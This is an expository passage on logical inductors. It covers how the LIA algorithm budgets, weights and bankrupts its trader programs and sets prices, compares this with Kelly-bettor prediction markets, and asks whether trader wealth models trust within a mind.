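# Trader wealth in logical inductors as a model of mind

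## What is a logical inductor, and what are its traders?

A logical inductor, or Garrabrant inductor, is a sequence of daily price lists for logical and mathematical statements that no efficient betting program can exploit. Each price is between 0 and 1 dollar and also serves as a probability, so the lists record how beliefs change over time. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced the concept in *Logical Induction* (2016), along with an algorithm, LIA, that produces such prices by simulating a market. The bettors in that market are programs called traders.

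Some writers see this market as a model of a mind, in which the traders are the mind's parts and a trader's wealth is how much the mind trusts that part. Parts would then gain or lose influence over what the mind believes, and perhaps over what it wants, depending on how well they forecast.

### Uncertainty about logical facts

Nobody knows whether the 10^100th decimal digit of pi is a 7. According to Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026), the record computation took a server nearly 110 days and reached 314 trillion digits, far short of that position. Yet the definition of pi fixes the digit, and anyone with enough time could work it out by calculation alone. This is logical uncertainty, as opposed to the empirical uncertainty of someone who has not seen how a coin landed. Without a shortcut for predicting the digit, a sensible person would put the probability that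 it is a 7 at about 10%.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow that answer. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, then the statement that it is a 7 is a truth of arithmetic, so every statement implies it, including "1+1=2". A perfect reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoner must be certain that it is not, so 10% is wrong in either case. The theory assumes that a reasoner has already drawn every consequence of what they know, an assumption philosophers call logical omniscience. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking took up the statistician Leonard Savage's version of the problem, in which a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi must compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computing costs more than the prize.

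One repair is to apply the rule only once somebody has proved that A implies B. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this leaves open the main question of what probability B should have before then.

Garrabrant and colleagues base their own solution on an old argument for probability theory. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each fair by the bettor's own probabilities but together are certain to lose money. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, in works published in 1931 and 1937, argued that rational beliefs don't allow a Dutch book, and used this to support the standard rules of probability. That standard is too strict for logical facts, because a bookmaker who has computed the digit can take a sure profit from anyone who offers bets on it at 10%. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore consider only bookmakers whose methods run in reasonable time, and they fault a set of beliefs only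 if such a bookmaker's profits can grow without limit.

### Shares, proofs and plausible worlds

In the formal version, the market assigns every statement S a price P_n(S) on each day n. A share of S is worth 1 dollar if S is true and nothing if S is false. If the statement about the digit has a price of 10 cents, traders can buy or sell shares of it at 10 cents that day, and we interpret this price as a probability of 10%.

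Proved statements reach the market through a deductive process, a program that releases a finite list of them each day and never withdraws one. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. A statement about a distant digit of pi, or its negation, appears only after an immense wait, and some statements have neither a proof nor a refutation.

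The framework uses worlds to value shares before the proofs arrive. A world assigns true or false to every statement. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything on that day's list true and follows propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". A world in which the digit both is and is not a 7 is never plausible, but one in which the digit is both a 7 and an 8 can remain plausible for a while, because ruling it out takes facts about numbers that the deductive process may not have released yet. The test is deliberately weak so that a computer can carry it out for any finite set of statements, whereas no program can check full consistency with arithmetic in general. As the list of proofs grows, some worlds stop being plausible, and they never become plausible again.

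### Traders and their orders

A trader is a program that produces one trading strategy for each day. The strategy is a rule that turns all prices up to and including that day's into an order to buy and sell.

One of the examples that Garrabrant and colleagues give is an order to buy 3 shares of one statement, A, at 40 cents and to sell 2 shares of another, B, at 30 cents. The purchase costs 1.20 dollars and the sale brings in 60 cents, so the net cost is 60 cents. The trader need not own any shares of B in order to sell them. It takes the price now and owes 1 dollar per share if B is true. What the position is worth depends on the world:

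| World | Value of the position, in dollars |
|---|---|
| A true, B true | −0.60 + 3 − 2 = +0.40 |
| A true, B false | −0.60 + 3 = +2.40 |
| A false, B true | −0.60 − 2 = −2.60 |
| A false, B false | −0.60 |

The position is worth zero at the market's own prices, as is every order, because traders always buy and sell at those prices. Suppose the deductive process then releases the statement "if B, then A". The world in the third row is no longer plausible, so the worst possible loss falls from $2.60 to $0.60, even though neither A nor B has been decided.

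Strategies must be continuous, meaning that a small change in prices produces only a small change in the order. This condition deals with a circularity, because orders depend on the day's prices, and the algorithm that simulates the market must take the orders into account when it chooses those prices. For example, a statement might be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought it below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or more would make money at every price, and no price would stop it from trading. A continuous strategy that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must have a price in between at which it does neither.

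By definition, a trader need not have an opinion about any statement. Suppose A costs 40 cents and "not A" costs 50 cents. A program that buys one share of each pays 90 cents for holdings worth 1 dollar in every plausible world, without estimating whether A is true. Garrabrant and colleagues count this among the main differences between their method and older ways of pooling expert forecasts, in which every expert has to predict. It also matters for the comparison with a mind, because a trader in the formal sense may have no beliefs or goals and need not be designed to make money.

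### Exploitation and the criterion

Let T_i(S) be the number of shares of S that a trader buys on day i, with a negative number for a sale. Let W(S) be 1 if S is true in the world W and 0 if it is false. After day n, the value in W of everything the trader has done so far is

V_n(W) = the sum, over all days i up to n and all statements S, of T_i(S) × (W(S) − P_i(S)).

The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days n and all worlds W plausible on day n, have a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, its plausible losses never exceed some fixed sum, while its plausible gains have no limit.

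A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits. This condition is called the logical induction criterion. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to produce its strategy for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n. In *Math for AI safety*, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) summarizes the criterion as the condition that no polynomial-time trader with bounded risk can make unbounded profit. The criterion allows bounded profits of any size.

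For example, suppose a market always prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader's worst plausible loss is the $4.50 it has spent by the end of day 9. From day 10 on, its shares are worth $1 each in every plausible world, so its profit grows by 50 cents a day forever.

A trader can exploit the market even if the deductive process never proves any statement the trader holds shares in. Suppose arithmetic proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost 5 dollars in total. Once the deductive process has listed "A or B", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least 10 dollars. If the prices stay where they are, the trader can repeat the purchase forever.

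A trader's gains can also be unbounded in some plausible worlds and bounded in others. Suppose the price of a statement that the deductive process will never refute sinks toward zero. A trader can buy one share when the price falls to 50 cents, another at 25 cents, and so on, halving the amount it spends each time. It accumulates an unlimited number of shares without ever spending more than 1 dollar in total. The trader loses at most that dollar in worlds where the statement is false, but its gains have no limit in worlds where the statement is true, which is enough for exploitation. The price of such a statement in a logical inductor may therefore be zero on some days, but it cannot converge to zero. A trader's worth also depends on which world is used to value its holdings.

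### Why prices settle down

Suppose the price of a statement keeps falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever. A trader can profit by buying below 40 cents and selling above 60, but this counts as exploitation only if there is a limit to its plausible losses. A trader that bought every day the price was below 40 cents might buy 10 shares in one slump, 100 in the next and 1,000 in the one after. It would profit on each completed round, but the amount at risk would grow without limit, so its plausible losses would have no limit either.

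Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by limiting the trader to one share. For the prices above, their trader starts buying when the price drops below 45 cents and holds a whole share by 40 cents. It starts selling above 55 cents and has sold everything by 60 cents. Trading gradually keeps the strategy continuous. This trader is never down by more than 45 cents, and each full swing of the price earns it at least 10 cents, so endless swings would bring it unlimited profit. No efficient trader can do that against a logical inductor, so the price of every statement must converge to a limit.

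Garrabrant and colleagues show that no computable function can give, for every theorem, a day after which its price stays close to 1 dollar. Such a function would let a computer decide which statements have proofs, which is impossible for arithmetic.

A similar argument gives the 10% for digits of pi. Consider an endless series of statements that some digit is a 7, at positions that grow so fast that no efficient method can predict the digits. If the nth statement repeatedly cost 9 cents or less on day n, a trader could buy it each time, while holding at most one share's worth of undecided statements at any moment. About one in ten of its shares would pay 1 dollar, and its profits would grow without limit. The prices on day n must therefore approach 10 cents. Each statement's price moves to 0 or 1 dollar only later, as the answer becomes available. This guarantee applies to the series in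 the long run and does not fix the price of the single statement about the 10^100th digit on any particular day.

### The criterion and the algorithm

The criterion is a property of prices alone. Its traders are all possible efficient programs, and they serve only as a test. They have no accounts, and what they would earn has no effect on the prices. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) states the criterion and derives its consequences without constructing an algorithm.

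How the prices were produced also doesn't affect whether they form a logical inductor. A logical inductor would still be one if its prices on the 23rd day were replaced with zero for every statement, because each trader can make only a finite profit from one bad day.

The logical induction algorithm (LIA) is one way to produce prices that meet the logical induction criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues use it to prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process, though it is far too slow for practical use. LIA uses the traders to compute its prices. Each day it takes into account more traders from a list of all efficient ones, holds them to fixed budgets, and sets prices at which their combined orders can gain almost nothing.

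*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) places logical induction in a family of learning systems built around internal markets. It treats the main result as an exact form of the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect the available information and so leave no reliable profit. This reading applies to any logical inductor, whether or not a market of funded traders produced its prices. The comparison between wealth and trust requires such a market, because traders have money that could affect the system's beliefs only in LIA and similar algorithms. A mind could have beliefs that meet the criterion without containing anything like a trader, so good beliefs alone are not evidence that a mind contains a market.

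## How does the algorithm fund traders and shut down those that lose?

LIA, the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues, computes each day's prices with three routines. Budgeter enforces budgets, TradingFirm runs many budgeted copies of each trader and adds up their orders, and MarketMaker sets the prices.

Each day, Budgeter recalculates a trader's position from its past orders, the past prices and the current list of proofs. None of these routines stores a balance. In a given world, a copy's wealth is its budget plus the net value of all its trades.

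### How Budgeter limits losses

A budget is a whole number of dollars, b. On day n, Budgeter first looks at the trader's record, using the value V_m(W) of all its trades up to day m in the world W. If V_m(W) was −b or less on any earlier day m, in any world that was plausible on that day, Budgeter replaces today's order with zero. Otherwise it multiplies the order by

the smallest value, over all worlds W plausible on day n, of 1 / max(1, L_n(W) / (b + V_{n−1}(W))).

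Here L_n(W) is what today's order would lose in W, and b + V_{n−1}(W) is the money the trader has left there. If the trader can cover the loss in every plausible world, the factor is 1 and the order goes through unchanged. If the order would lose twice the trader's remaining money in even one plausible world, the factor is at most one half.

For example, suppose a trader with a budget of 1 dollar has so far bought one share of A at 50 cents. Today it orders 2 shares of B at 40 cents each. The deductive process has released nothing about A or B, so all four combinations of true and false are plausible. In the worlds where A is false, the trader has 50 cents left. If B is false too, the order would lose 80 cents, or 1.6 times what the trader has left. Budgeter therefore divides the order by 1.6, and the trader buys 1.25 shares for 50 cents.

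| World | Value before today's order, in dollars | After buying 1.25 shares of B | After buying 2 shares of B, as ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true, B true | +0.50 | +1.25 | +1.70 |
| A true, B false | +0.50 | 0.00 | −0.30 |
| A false, B true | −0.50 | +0.25 | +0.70 |
| A false, B false | −0.50 | −1.00 | −1.30 |

If the deductive process had already released "A or B", the world in the last row would not be plausible. The full order could then leave the trader down by at most 30 cents, so Budgeter would not have reduced it. Whether a trader can afford an order therefore depends partly on what the proofs so far imply about how its bets are related.

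### What bankruptcy means

The day after this purchase, Budgeter shuts the copy down for good. It checks the orders the trader asked for, before any scaling, and the full order would have taken the trader to −1.30 dollars, past its limit of −1. The same thing happens every time Budgeter reduces an order, because it reduces only orders that would break the budget in some plausible world. A copy therefore trades in full until its last trade, which Budgeter may reduce.

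The one-day delay is there because orders must change continuously with the day's prices. If Budgeter cancelled an order when today's price made it too expensive, the order would jump to zero at that price, so Budgeter scales the order down instead. The shutdown can be abrupt because it depends only on earlier days, whose prices are already fixed.

The copy stays shut down even if a later proof makes its trades profitable. Suppose the deductive process releases B on the day after the purchase. The copy still holds its share of A and its 1.25 shares of B, so it is now up by at least 25 cents in every plausible world and has at least $1.25 counting its budget. Budgeter still blocks its orders, because its check also covers the day of the purchase, using the worlds that were plausible then. If the proof of B had come out on the day of the purchase, the copy would have bought shares of both A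 and B and survived.

A trader can go bankrupt without making a bad bet. Suppose the proofs of a series of theorems take 1 day, 10 days, 100 days and so on to appear, and a trader buys a share of the nth theorem on day n, always at 50 cents. Each share will eventually be worth 1 dollar, but until its proof appears, it is worth nothing in some plausible world. After its purchase on day 4, the trader has spent 2 dollars on four shares and only the first theorem has been proved, so its worst plausible loss is 1 dollar. Budgeter therefore shuts down the copy with a budget of 1 dollar on day 5. Unproved shares accumulate faster than proofs arrive, so Budgeter eventually shuts down the copies with larger budgets too.

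Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem as they do with the digits of pi, by having their trader for such a series never hold more than one unproved share in total. To survive in LIA, a trader must therefore limit its open bets as well as forecast well. Shares in a statement that has neither a proof nor a refutation are a permanent risk, since they are always worth zero in some plausible world.

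### How TradingFirm runs many copies of each trader

A trader that exploits the market has a limit on its plausible losses, but LIA does not know in advance what that limit is. A budget that is too small would shut down a trader that was going to succeed. TradingFirm deals with this by running every trader with every budget: 1 dollar, 2 dollars, 3 dollars and so on. It numbers the traders k = 1, 2, 3, ... and gives the copy of trader k with budget b the weight 2^(−k−b). The firm's order on day n is

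the sum, over all k and all b, of 2^(−k−b) × (the order of trader k on day n, as limited by Budgeter with budget b).

For instance, the copy of trader 1 with a budget of 1 dollar has a weight of 1/4, so when it buys 1.25 shares, it adds 0.3125 shares to the firm's order.

In the example with A and B, the copy with a budget of 2 dollars has half the weight of the copy with a budget of 1 dollar. The full order takes it to −1.30 dollars in its worst plausible world, within its limit, so it buys both shares of B and keeps trading. Copies with larger budgets do the same. If the proof of B arrives, all these copies are up by at least 70 cents in every plausible world and can place larger orders, while the bankrupt copy stays shut.

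Together, all the copies of trader k have a weight of 2^(−k), and the copy with a budget of 1 dollar accounts for half of it. The bankruptcy therefore halves the trader's total weight. If its plausible losses later reach 2 dollars, the weight halves again, and so on for each further dollar. (Whether a trader's influence also grows when it wins is a separate question.)

Bankruptcy never removes all of a trader's copies at once. By any given day a trader has placed only finitely many orders, so TradingFirm can compute an upper bound on what the trader could have lost at any prices. Budgeter does not interfere with copies whose budgets exceed that bound, so TradingFirm can add them together as a single term, which makes the infinite sum above computable. If a trader's plausible losses grow without limit, each copy eventually shuts down, but some are still trading on any given day. If its plausible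 losses stay below some limit, all the copies with budgets above that limit trade forever.

### How new traders enter

Trader k places its first order on day k, so the firm contains one trader on day 1 and a hundred by day 100. A trader that exploits the market would still do so after a late start, because it misses only finitely many days, and its profit or loss on those days is finite.

TradingFirm needs a list that includes every efficient trader, but no general method can determine whether a program always finishes in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore list pairs, each with a program and a polynomial. On day n, TradingFirm runs the program for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program has not produced a valid trading strategy by then, that trader makes no trades that day.

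This list contains every efficient trader infinitely many times, since pairing the same program with a larger polynomial gives the same orders. Budgeter counts losses only from the day a trader enters. A strategy that has lost heavily therefore returns later under a higher number, with none of its earlier losses counted and a full set of budgets, but with far less weight. If trader 3 reappears as trader 20, its copies start with 1/131,072 of their original weight.

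### How MarketMaker finds the prices

The firm's order depends on today's prices, which MarketMaker has yet to choose. *Defensive Forecasting*, a 2005 paper by Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, gives a simple solution to this problem when there is only one statement. In the paper's game, a gambler commits to a continuous rule that sets the bet for every probability a forecaster might announce. If the rule gives a bet of zero at some probability, the forecaster announces that probability. If the gambler would buy at every price, the forecaster announces 1, and if the gambler would sell at every price, the forecaster announces 0. In all three cases the gambler cannot make money, whatever happens next.

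*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) presents this as a short search. The program tries a price of 1, then 0. If neither works, the gambler must switch from buying to selling at some price in between, and the program finds that price by repeatedly halving the interval.

The forecaster in this game needs no theory about the events. Vovk and colleagues tried the method with a betting rule that looks for probabilities at which past forecasts were too high or too low. On 1,000 random bits, the forecasts were almost indistinguishable from a standard estimate based on the frequency of ones so far. When 1,000 zeros followed, the forecasts fell fairly quickly. MarketMaker likewise uses no theory of mathematics, so any knowledge in LIA's prices has to come from the traders.

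With many statements, MarketMaker cannot set the prices one at a time, because an order for A may depend on the price of B and vice versa. Garrabrant and colleagues use a rule that adjusts all prices together. For any list of prices, the rule adds to each price the number of shares the firm would buy at those prices, or subtracts the number it would sell, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. They admit that adding a number of shares to a price is odd, but the rule works.

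By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices, any statement the firm is buying must already cost 1 dollar, and any statement it is selling must be priced at zero. The firm's order therefore cannot make money in any world, because a share pays at most 1 dollar and selling at zero brings in nothing.

The exact solution may involve irrational numbers, but LIA's prices have to be fractions. MarketMaker goes through all possible lists of fractions until it finds one at which the firm gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in every world. The limit is 50 cents on day 1, 25 cents on day 2, and so on. A suitable list always exists because the firm's order varies continuously with prices, so prices close enough to the exact solution give almost the same result. MarketMaker can check each list in finite time because the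 order involves only finitely many statements. Statements that nobody trades that day get a price of zero.

For example, suppose on day 2 traders 1 and 2 place their first orders, both for a statement A. If its price is p dollars, trader 1 orders 5 × (0.60 − p) shares and trader 2 orders 5 × (0.30 − p), where a negative number means a sale. Neither trader risks enough for Budgeter to change its order. At 50 cents, trader 1 buys half a share and trader 2 sells one share. The copies of trader 1 have a total weight of 1/2 and those of trader 2 have 1/4, so each side trades a quarter of a share and the orders cancel. If A is true, trader 1's copies gain 12.5 cents and trader 2's lose the same amount. If A is false, the gains and losses are reversed.

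MarketMaker might also stop at 40 cents. The firm then buys a net 0.375 of a share and gains 22.5 cents if A is true, which is within the 25 cents allowed on day 2. If the firm placed the same combined order on day 10, the limit would be about a tenth of a cent, so the price would have to be within about a twentieth of a cent of 50 cents.

### Where the money comes from

We can treat each copy's budget, multiplied by its weight, as its starting money. The copy of trader k with budget b then begins with b × 2^(−k−b) dollars. For trader 1, this is 25 cents for the copy with a budget of 1 dollar, 25 cents for the copy with 2 dollars, 18.75 cents for the copy with 3 dollars, and so on, for a total of 1 dollar. Trader 2's copies have 50 cents altogether, trader 3's have 25 cents, and each later trader has half as much as the one before. All the starting money adds up to 2 dollars:

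(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...) × (1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/8 + ...) = 1 × 2 = 2.

MarketMaker limits the firm's total gain in every world to at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... dollars, which stays below 1 dollar after any number of days. Budgeter keeps each copy's wealth at or above zero in every plausible world. The total wealth of all traders is therefore at least zero and less than 3 dollars in every plausible world, however long the market runs.

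A trader that makes large gains must therefore win most of the money from other traders. Suppose trader 1's copies have together gained $1.50 in some plausible world. The firm as a whole has gained less than $1 there, so the other traders have together lost more than 50 cents. The traders can also lose money as a group, for example when the firm buys a false statement for $1, but their total losses can't exceed the $2 they started with.

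These limits are the core of the proof that LIA is a logical inductor. After weighting, the other copies together can lose at most 2 dollars and the firm gains less than 1 dollar, so no copy can gain 3 dollars. Without the weighting, a copy of trader k with budget b gains less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. With a budget of 1 dollar, the limit is 12 dollars for trader 1 and 6,144 dollars for trader 10. If an efficient trader could exploit the market, its copies with large enough budgets would trade in full forever, and their gains would eventually exceed these limits.

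The exact weights are not essential, but the total starting money has to be finite, because otherwise the losers could cancel out a winner's unlimited gains. *Forecasting using incomplete models (2017)* uses a similar construction to forecast sequences of observations, and it also permanently shuts down a gambler that exceeds its budget. Its weights fall much more slowly than LIA's, in proportion to 1/b³ for the budget b and 1/k² for the kth gambler. In dollars, the starting money would total at most π⁴/36, or about $2.71. The tenth gambler gets about 0.6% of it, compared with about 0.1% for the tenth trader in LIA.

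A trader's starting wealth therefore depends on a choice of weights and on its place in an arbitrary list. In a mind that worked like LIA, some parts would start with far more money than others before forecasting anything.

### How bankruptcies correct prices

Without budgets, a bad trader could keep a wrong price in place. Suppose the deductive process has released "1+1=2", but the statement's price is still 50 cents. From day 2 on, trader 2 buys one share a day and trader 1 sells half a share a day, whatever the price, while all other traders ignore the statement. After weighting, these two each trade a quarter of a share, so their orders cancel. Every price then passes MarketMaker's test, and the price could stay at 50 cents forever. Trader 2 would exploit the market, but trader 1's losses would cancel trader 2's gains in the firm's accounts.

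This can't last when traders have budgets. Trader 1 loses 25 cents a day in every plausible world, so after four days its copy with a 1-dollar budget is bankrupt, and the trader's total weight falls from 1/2 to 1/4. The firm now buys a net eighth of a share a day. To keep the firm's gain within the limit, MarketMaker must set the price to at least 87.5 cents on day 6 and above 99 cents by day 10.

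Budgeter is the only routine that uses the list of proofs. MarketMaker checks its prices against every world, including worlds where "1+1=2" is false, and has no instruction to raise the price of a proved statement to 1 dollar. Traders may search for proofs with their own programs, but the list itself can affect prices only by changing which orders Budgeter reduces or blocks. In this example, the price rises because the seller uses up its budgets and the buyer doesn't.

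## Does a trader's influence grow with its wealth?

In LIA, successful traders move prices more only if they bet more as they win. A common summary of LIA, that successful traders get richer and so move prices more, omits this condition. The summary is exactly right for some other markets.

### A budget is only a cap

In the earlier example with the statement A, trader 1 orders 5 × (0.60 − p) shares at a price of p dollars and trader 2 orders 5 × (0.30 − p). Their copies have total weights of 1/2 and 1/4, so the weighted orders cancel at 50 cents. That price is an average of 60 and 30 cents in which the 60 counts twice as much, because trader 1 has twice the weight.

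Now suppose trader 1 has won 2 dollars from other traders by betting on other statements. Its copy with a budget of 1 dollar has tripled its money, but the price of A is still 50 cents. Trader 1 orders as many shares as before, and TradingFirm gives the order the same weight. Budgeter can shrink an order but never enlarge it, so the extra money matters only if trader 1 places an order that it could not have covered earlier.

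If trader 1 doubled its order to 10 × (0.60 − p), the price would rise to 54 cents. It would also rise to 54 cents if trader 1 kept its order the same and trader 2's copy with a 1-dollar budget went bankrupt, since that would halve trader 2's total weight. Heavy losses therefore reduce a trader's influence whatever it does, while gains increase its influence only if it raises its stakes. A trader that never raises its stakes can still eventually decide a price. The buyer of "1+1=2" did so with one share a day because the seller's copies kept going bankrupt.

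### Versions that reinvest their winnings

LIA's list contains every efficient trader, so if one trader forecasts well but always bets the same amount, others on the list make the same forecasts and raise their bets as they win.

Suppose a new statement appears every day at a price of 50 cents, and the deductive process settles it before the next day. Traders 40 and 41 use the same forecasting method, which picks the right side 60% of the time. Trader 40 always bets on one share, so it gains 10 cents a day on average. Its copies have a total weight of 2^(−40), so they would need about 30 billion years to win 1 dollar after weighting.

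Trader 41 starts with 1 dollar and bets 20% of its current money each day. A win increases its money by 20% and a loss reduces it by 20%, so at a 60% win rate its money grows about 2% a day. After about 1,410 days, less than four years, its money has multiplied by 2^41, or about 2.2 trillion, which makes up for its tiny weight. Its copies now control about 1 dollar after weighting, out of a total for all traders that can never exceed 3 dollars. In practice, the price would not stay at 50 cents that long, because trader 41's growing orders would push it toward the method's forecasts.

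Trader 41 has to calculate the size of its own bets. If it ordered a million shares every day, Budgeter would cut the first order down to what each copy could afford, then shut down every copy the next day that could not have covered the full order.

With this reply, the summary holds for forecasting methods but not for individual programs. A method that keeps finding wrong prices gains influence through whichever traders reinvest its profits, while trader 40 has the same small influence on prices as on its first day. The method's influence also stops growing once prices match its forecasts, because it can no longer profit. The proof that LIA works needs only a finite total budget and a limit on each copy's losses, so it does not establish that most of the money ends up with traders that reinvest.

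### A market where the summary is exact

*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) analyzes a market in which each participant's influence exactly matches its wealth. Each participant assigns a probability to each event and uses it to decide what fraction of its wealth to bet.

A Kelly bettor maximizes the expected logarithm of its wealth, which gives the fastest long-run growth. A gambler who maximized expected profit would stake everything on any favorable bet and eventually lose it all. If the Kelly bettor's probability for the event is p and the price m is lower, it spends a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of its wealth on shares. If p is lower than m, it bets a fraction (m − p)/m against the event. Trader 41 followed this rule. With a probability of 60% and a price of 50 cents, the fraction is 0.1/0.5, or 20%.

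Equivalently, the bettor divides all its wealth w between the two outcomes in proportion to its probabilities, spending pw on "yes" shares at m dollars each and (1 − p)w on "no" shares at 1 − m dollars each. A "yes" share and a "no" share together always pay 1 dollar, so each such pair the bettor holds is equivalent to 1 dollar in cash.

It follows that if the market neither adds nor removes money, the price m is the average of the bettors' probabilities, weighted by wealth. In such a market, the bettors must together hold as many "yes" shares as "no" shares. If their total wealth is 1 and M is the sum of every bettor's wealth times its probability, they hold M/m "yes" shares and (1 − M)/(1 − m) "no" shares, which are equal only when m = M.

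Suppose three bettors have wealth of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and give the event probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The price is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.64.

If the event happens, a bettor's "yes" shares pay pw/m. If it doesn't, the "no" shares pay (1 − p)w/(1 − m).

| Bettor | Probability | Wealth before | Wealth if the event happens | Wealth if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
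| Ben | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Cal | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.44 |

If the three then bet on a similar event with the same probabilities as before, the new price is about 0.76 if the first event happened and 0.42 if it did not. The price changes only because the first bet moved money between them.

Bayes' rule gives the same results as these new levels of wealth. Suppose someone believes that exactly one of the three has the right probabilities, and gives Ann a 50% chance of being that one, Ben 30% and Cal 20%. That person's probability for the event is 0.64. After seeing it happen, they should multiply Ann's chance by 0.9/0.64, which gives about 70%, the same as Ann's new wealth. In this market, wealth measures how strongly the evidence so far supports each bettor, given the shares they started with.

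Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated the process with 100 Kelly bettors who started with equal wealth and each assigned a fixed, randomly chosen probability to a repeated event. After the event had happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, the richest bettors were those with probabilities near 2/3. The distribution of wealth fitted the curve that Bayes' rule gives for someone who initially considered every frequency equally likely. Over 150 rounds, the price stayed very close to the event's frequency so far.

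A Kelly bettor can become very poor but never goes bankrupt, unless it gave a probability of zero to something that then happened. If the event in the example happens ten times in a row, Cal is left with about a ten-millionth of the money. But if the event then doesn't happen in any of the next eight rounds, Cal is richer than Ann again. In LIA, a copy that Budgeter has shut down never recovers, no matter how good its later forecasts would have been.

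### What the starting wealth costs

The Kelly market also limits the harm from a bad initial distribution of wealth. Beygelzimer and colleagues measure errors by log loss. In each round a forecaster's loss is −ln(q), where q is the probability it gave to what actually happened. Let L be the market's total loss and L_i the total loss of a bettor who started with a share w_i of the money. Then, for every bettor and every sequence of outcomes,

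L ≤ L_i + ln(1/w_i).

Each round multiplies a bettor's wealth by its probability for the actual outcome, divided by the market's probability for that outcome. After any number of rounds, the bettor's wealth is therefore w_i × e^(L − L_i). Total wealth is 1, so this is at most 1, and taking logarithms gives the limit L ≤ L_i + ln(1/w_i).

In total, the market can do worse than Ann by at most ln 2, or about 0.69, and worse than Cal by at most ln 5, or about 1.61. These limits don't grow with the number of rounds, and they hold even if an adversary picks the outcomes. If the best forecaster started with only 2^(−41) of the money, the limit would be about 28.4, which is large but still fixed.

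### Influence also depends on how boldly a trader bets

Many gamblers bet only a fraction of what Kelly's formula recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that a bettor with probability p who bets a fraction f of the Kelly amount behaves exactly like a full Kelly bettor who has partly deferred to the market price m and holds the probability f × p + (1 − f) × m. The price is still an average of everyone's own probabilities, but each bettor's weight is now their wealth times f.

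If Ann bets only a fifth of the Kelly amount while Ben and Cal bet in full, her wealth counts as 0.1 instead of 0.5 in setting the price. The price drops from 64 cents to about 47 cents, although Ann is still the richest of the three. Caution can be sensible, since the market price is often more accurate than any participant's forecast. Beygelzimer and colleagues mention an online sports forecasting contest in which the simple average of the forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants.

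In a second simulation, all 100 bettors bet only a fifth of the Kelly amount. Wealth stayed more evenly spread than it would have under Bayes' rule, and the price kept fluctuating instead of settling near the overall frequency. The price closely followed a frequency that gives each round 4% less weight than the one after it. How much the bettors stake can therefore change how the market price responds to evidence, even if their forecasts stay the same.

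With other betting rules, wealth may have no bearing on influence. Economists often study traders with constant absolute risk aversion, who are as willing to risk 10 dollars when rich as when poor, so their bets, much like those of trader 40, don't grow with their wealth. In a market of such traders, the price is a weighted geometric average of their probabilities. Beygelzimer and colleagues also warn that in a mixed market, a Kelly bettor might take money from others who forecast better but bet less well. Wealth would then partly reflect skill at betting, and the richest trader need not be the most accurate.

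LIA also differs from the Kelly market because many of its traders have no probabilities and its bets can stay open forever. The Kelly formula for updating wealth needs a settled outcome in every round. LIA does include traders that use Kelly's formula to bet on statements that are settled quickly, but they share the market with all the other traders.

### Does wealth mean anything in LIA?

One can object that wealth has little meaning in LIA because the starting budgets are arbitrary. Trader 1 gets a thousand times as much money as trader 11 only because it comes earlier on the list, and LIA's guarantees hold whichever program comes first. If a trader's money represented how much a reasoner trusts it, there should be a better reason for the difference.

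The starting wealth of LIA's traders is arbitrary, but Bayes' rule also specifies only how to change probabilities in response to evidence and leaves the initial ones open. This can be tolerable. In the Kelly market, a poor choice of starting wealth adds a fixed amount to the market's total loss, and the evidence eventually outweighs it. LIA's traders likewise gain and lose money for reasons unrelated to their place on the list.

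The starting point can matter for a very long time, however. Trader 41 needed almost four years of steady success to overcome its position, and a trader in position 1,000 would need about 94 years at the same rate. The effect can be permanent for statements that arithmetic neither proves nor refutes, because different lists can lead to different limiting prices and no proof will ever correct them. A mind built this way would keep some opinions that came only from the order of its parts.

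A more damaging objection is that LIA must run every trader that has entered, every day, regardless of how it has done. It can't skip a trader after some of its copies go bankrupt, because copies with larger budgets may still be trading. It can't ignore a trader with a tiny weight either, because unlimited profits are still unlimited after division by a trillion. A trader's wealth therefore never affects whether LIA runs it, whereas a person who has stopped trusting a theory usually also stops working out what it predicts. An auction that ran only the hypotheses with money left to bid would be closer to the ordinary idea of trust.

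The money still matters, because LIA needs budgets and a finite total to stop traders from exploiting its prices. But LIA does not need any particular trader to be rich, so a trader's balance on a given day is weak evidence of how good its forecasts are. The balance is better evidence if we also know what the trader started with and how it bets.

### Fitting a market to any logical inductor

LIA is one market that produces a logical inductor. A converse theorem states that for any logical inductor, however it computes its prices, some market of budgeted traders is consistent with exactly those prices. That market includes all the efficient traders and one additional trader, called the counterparty.

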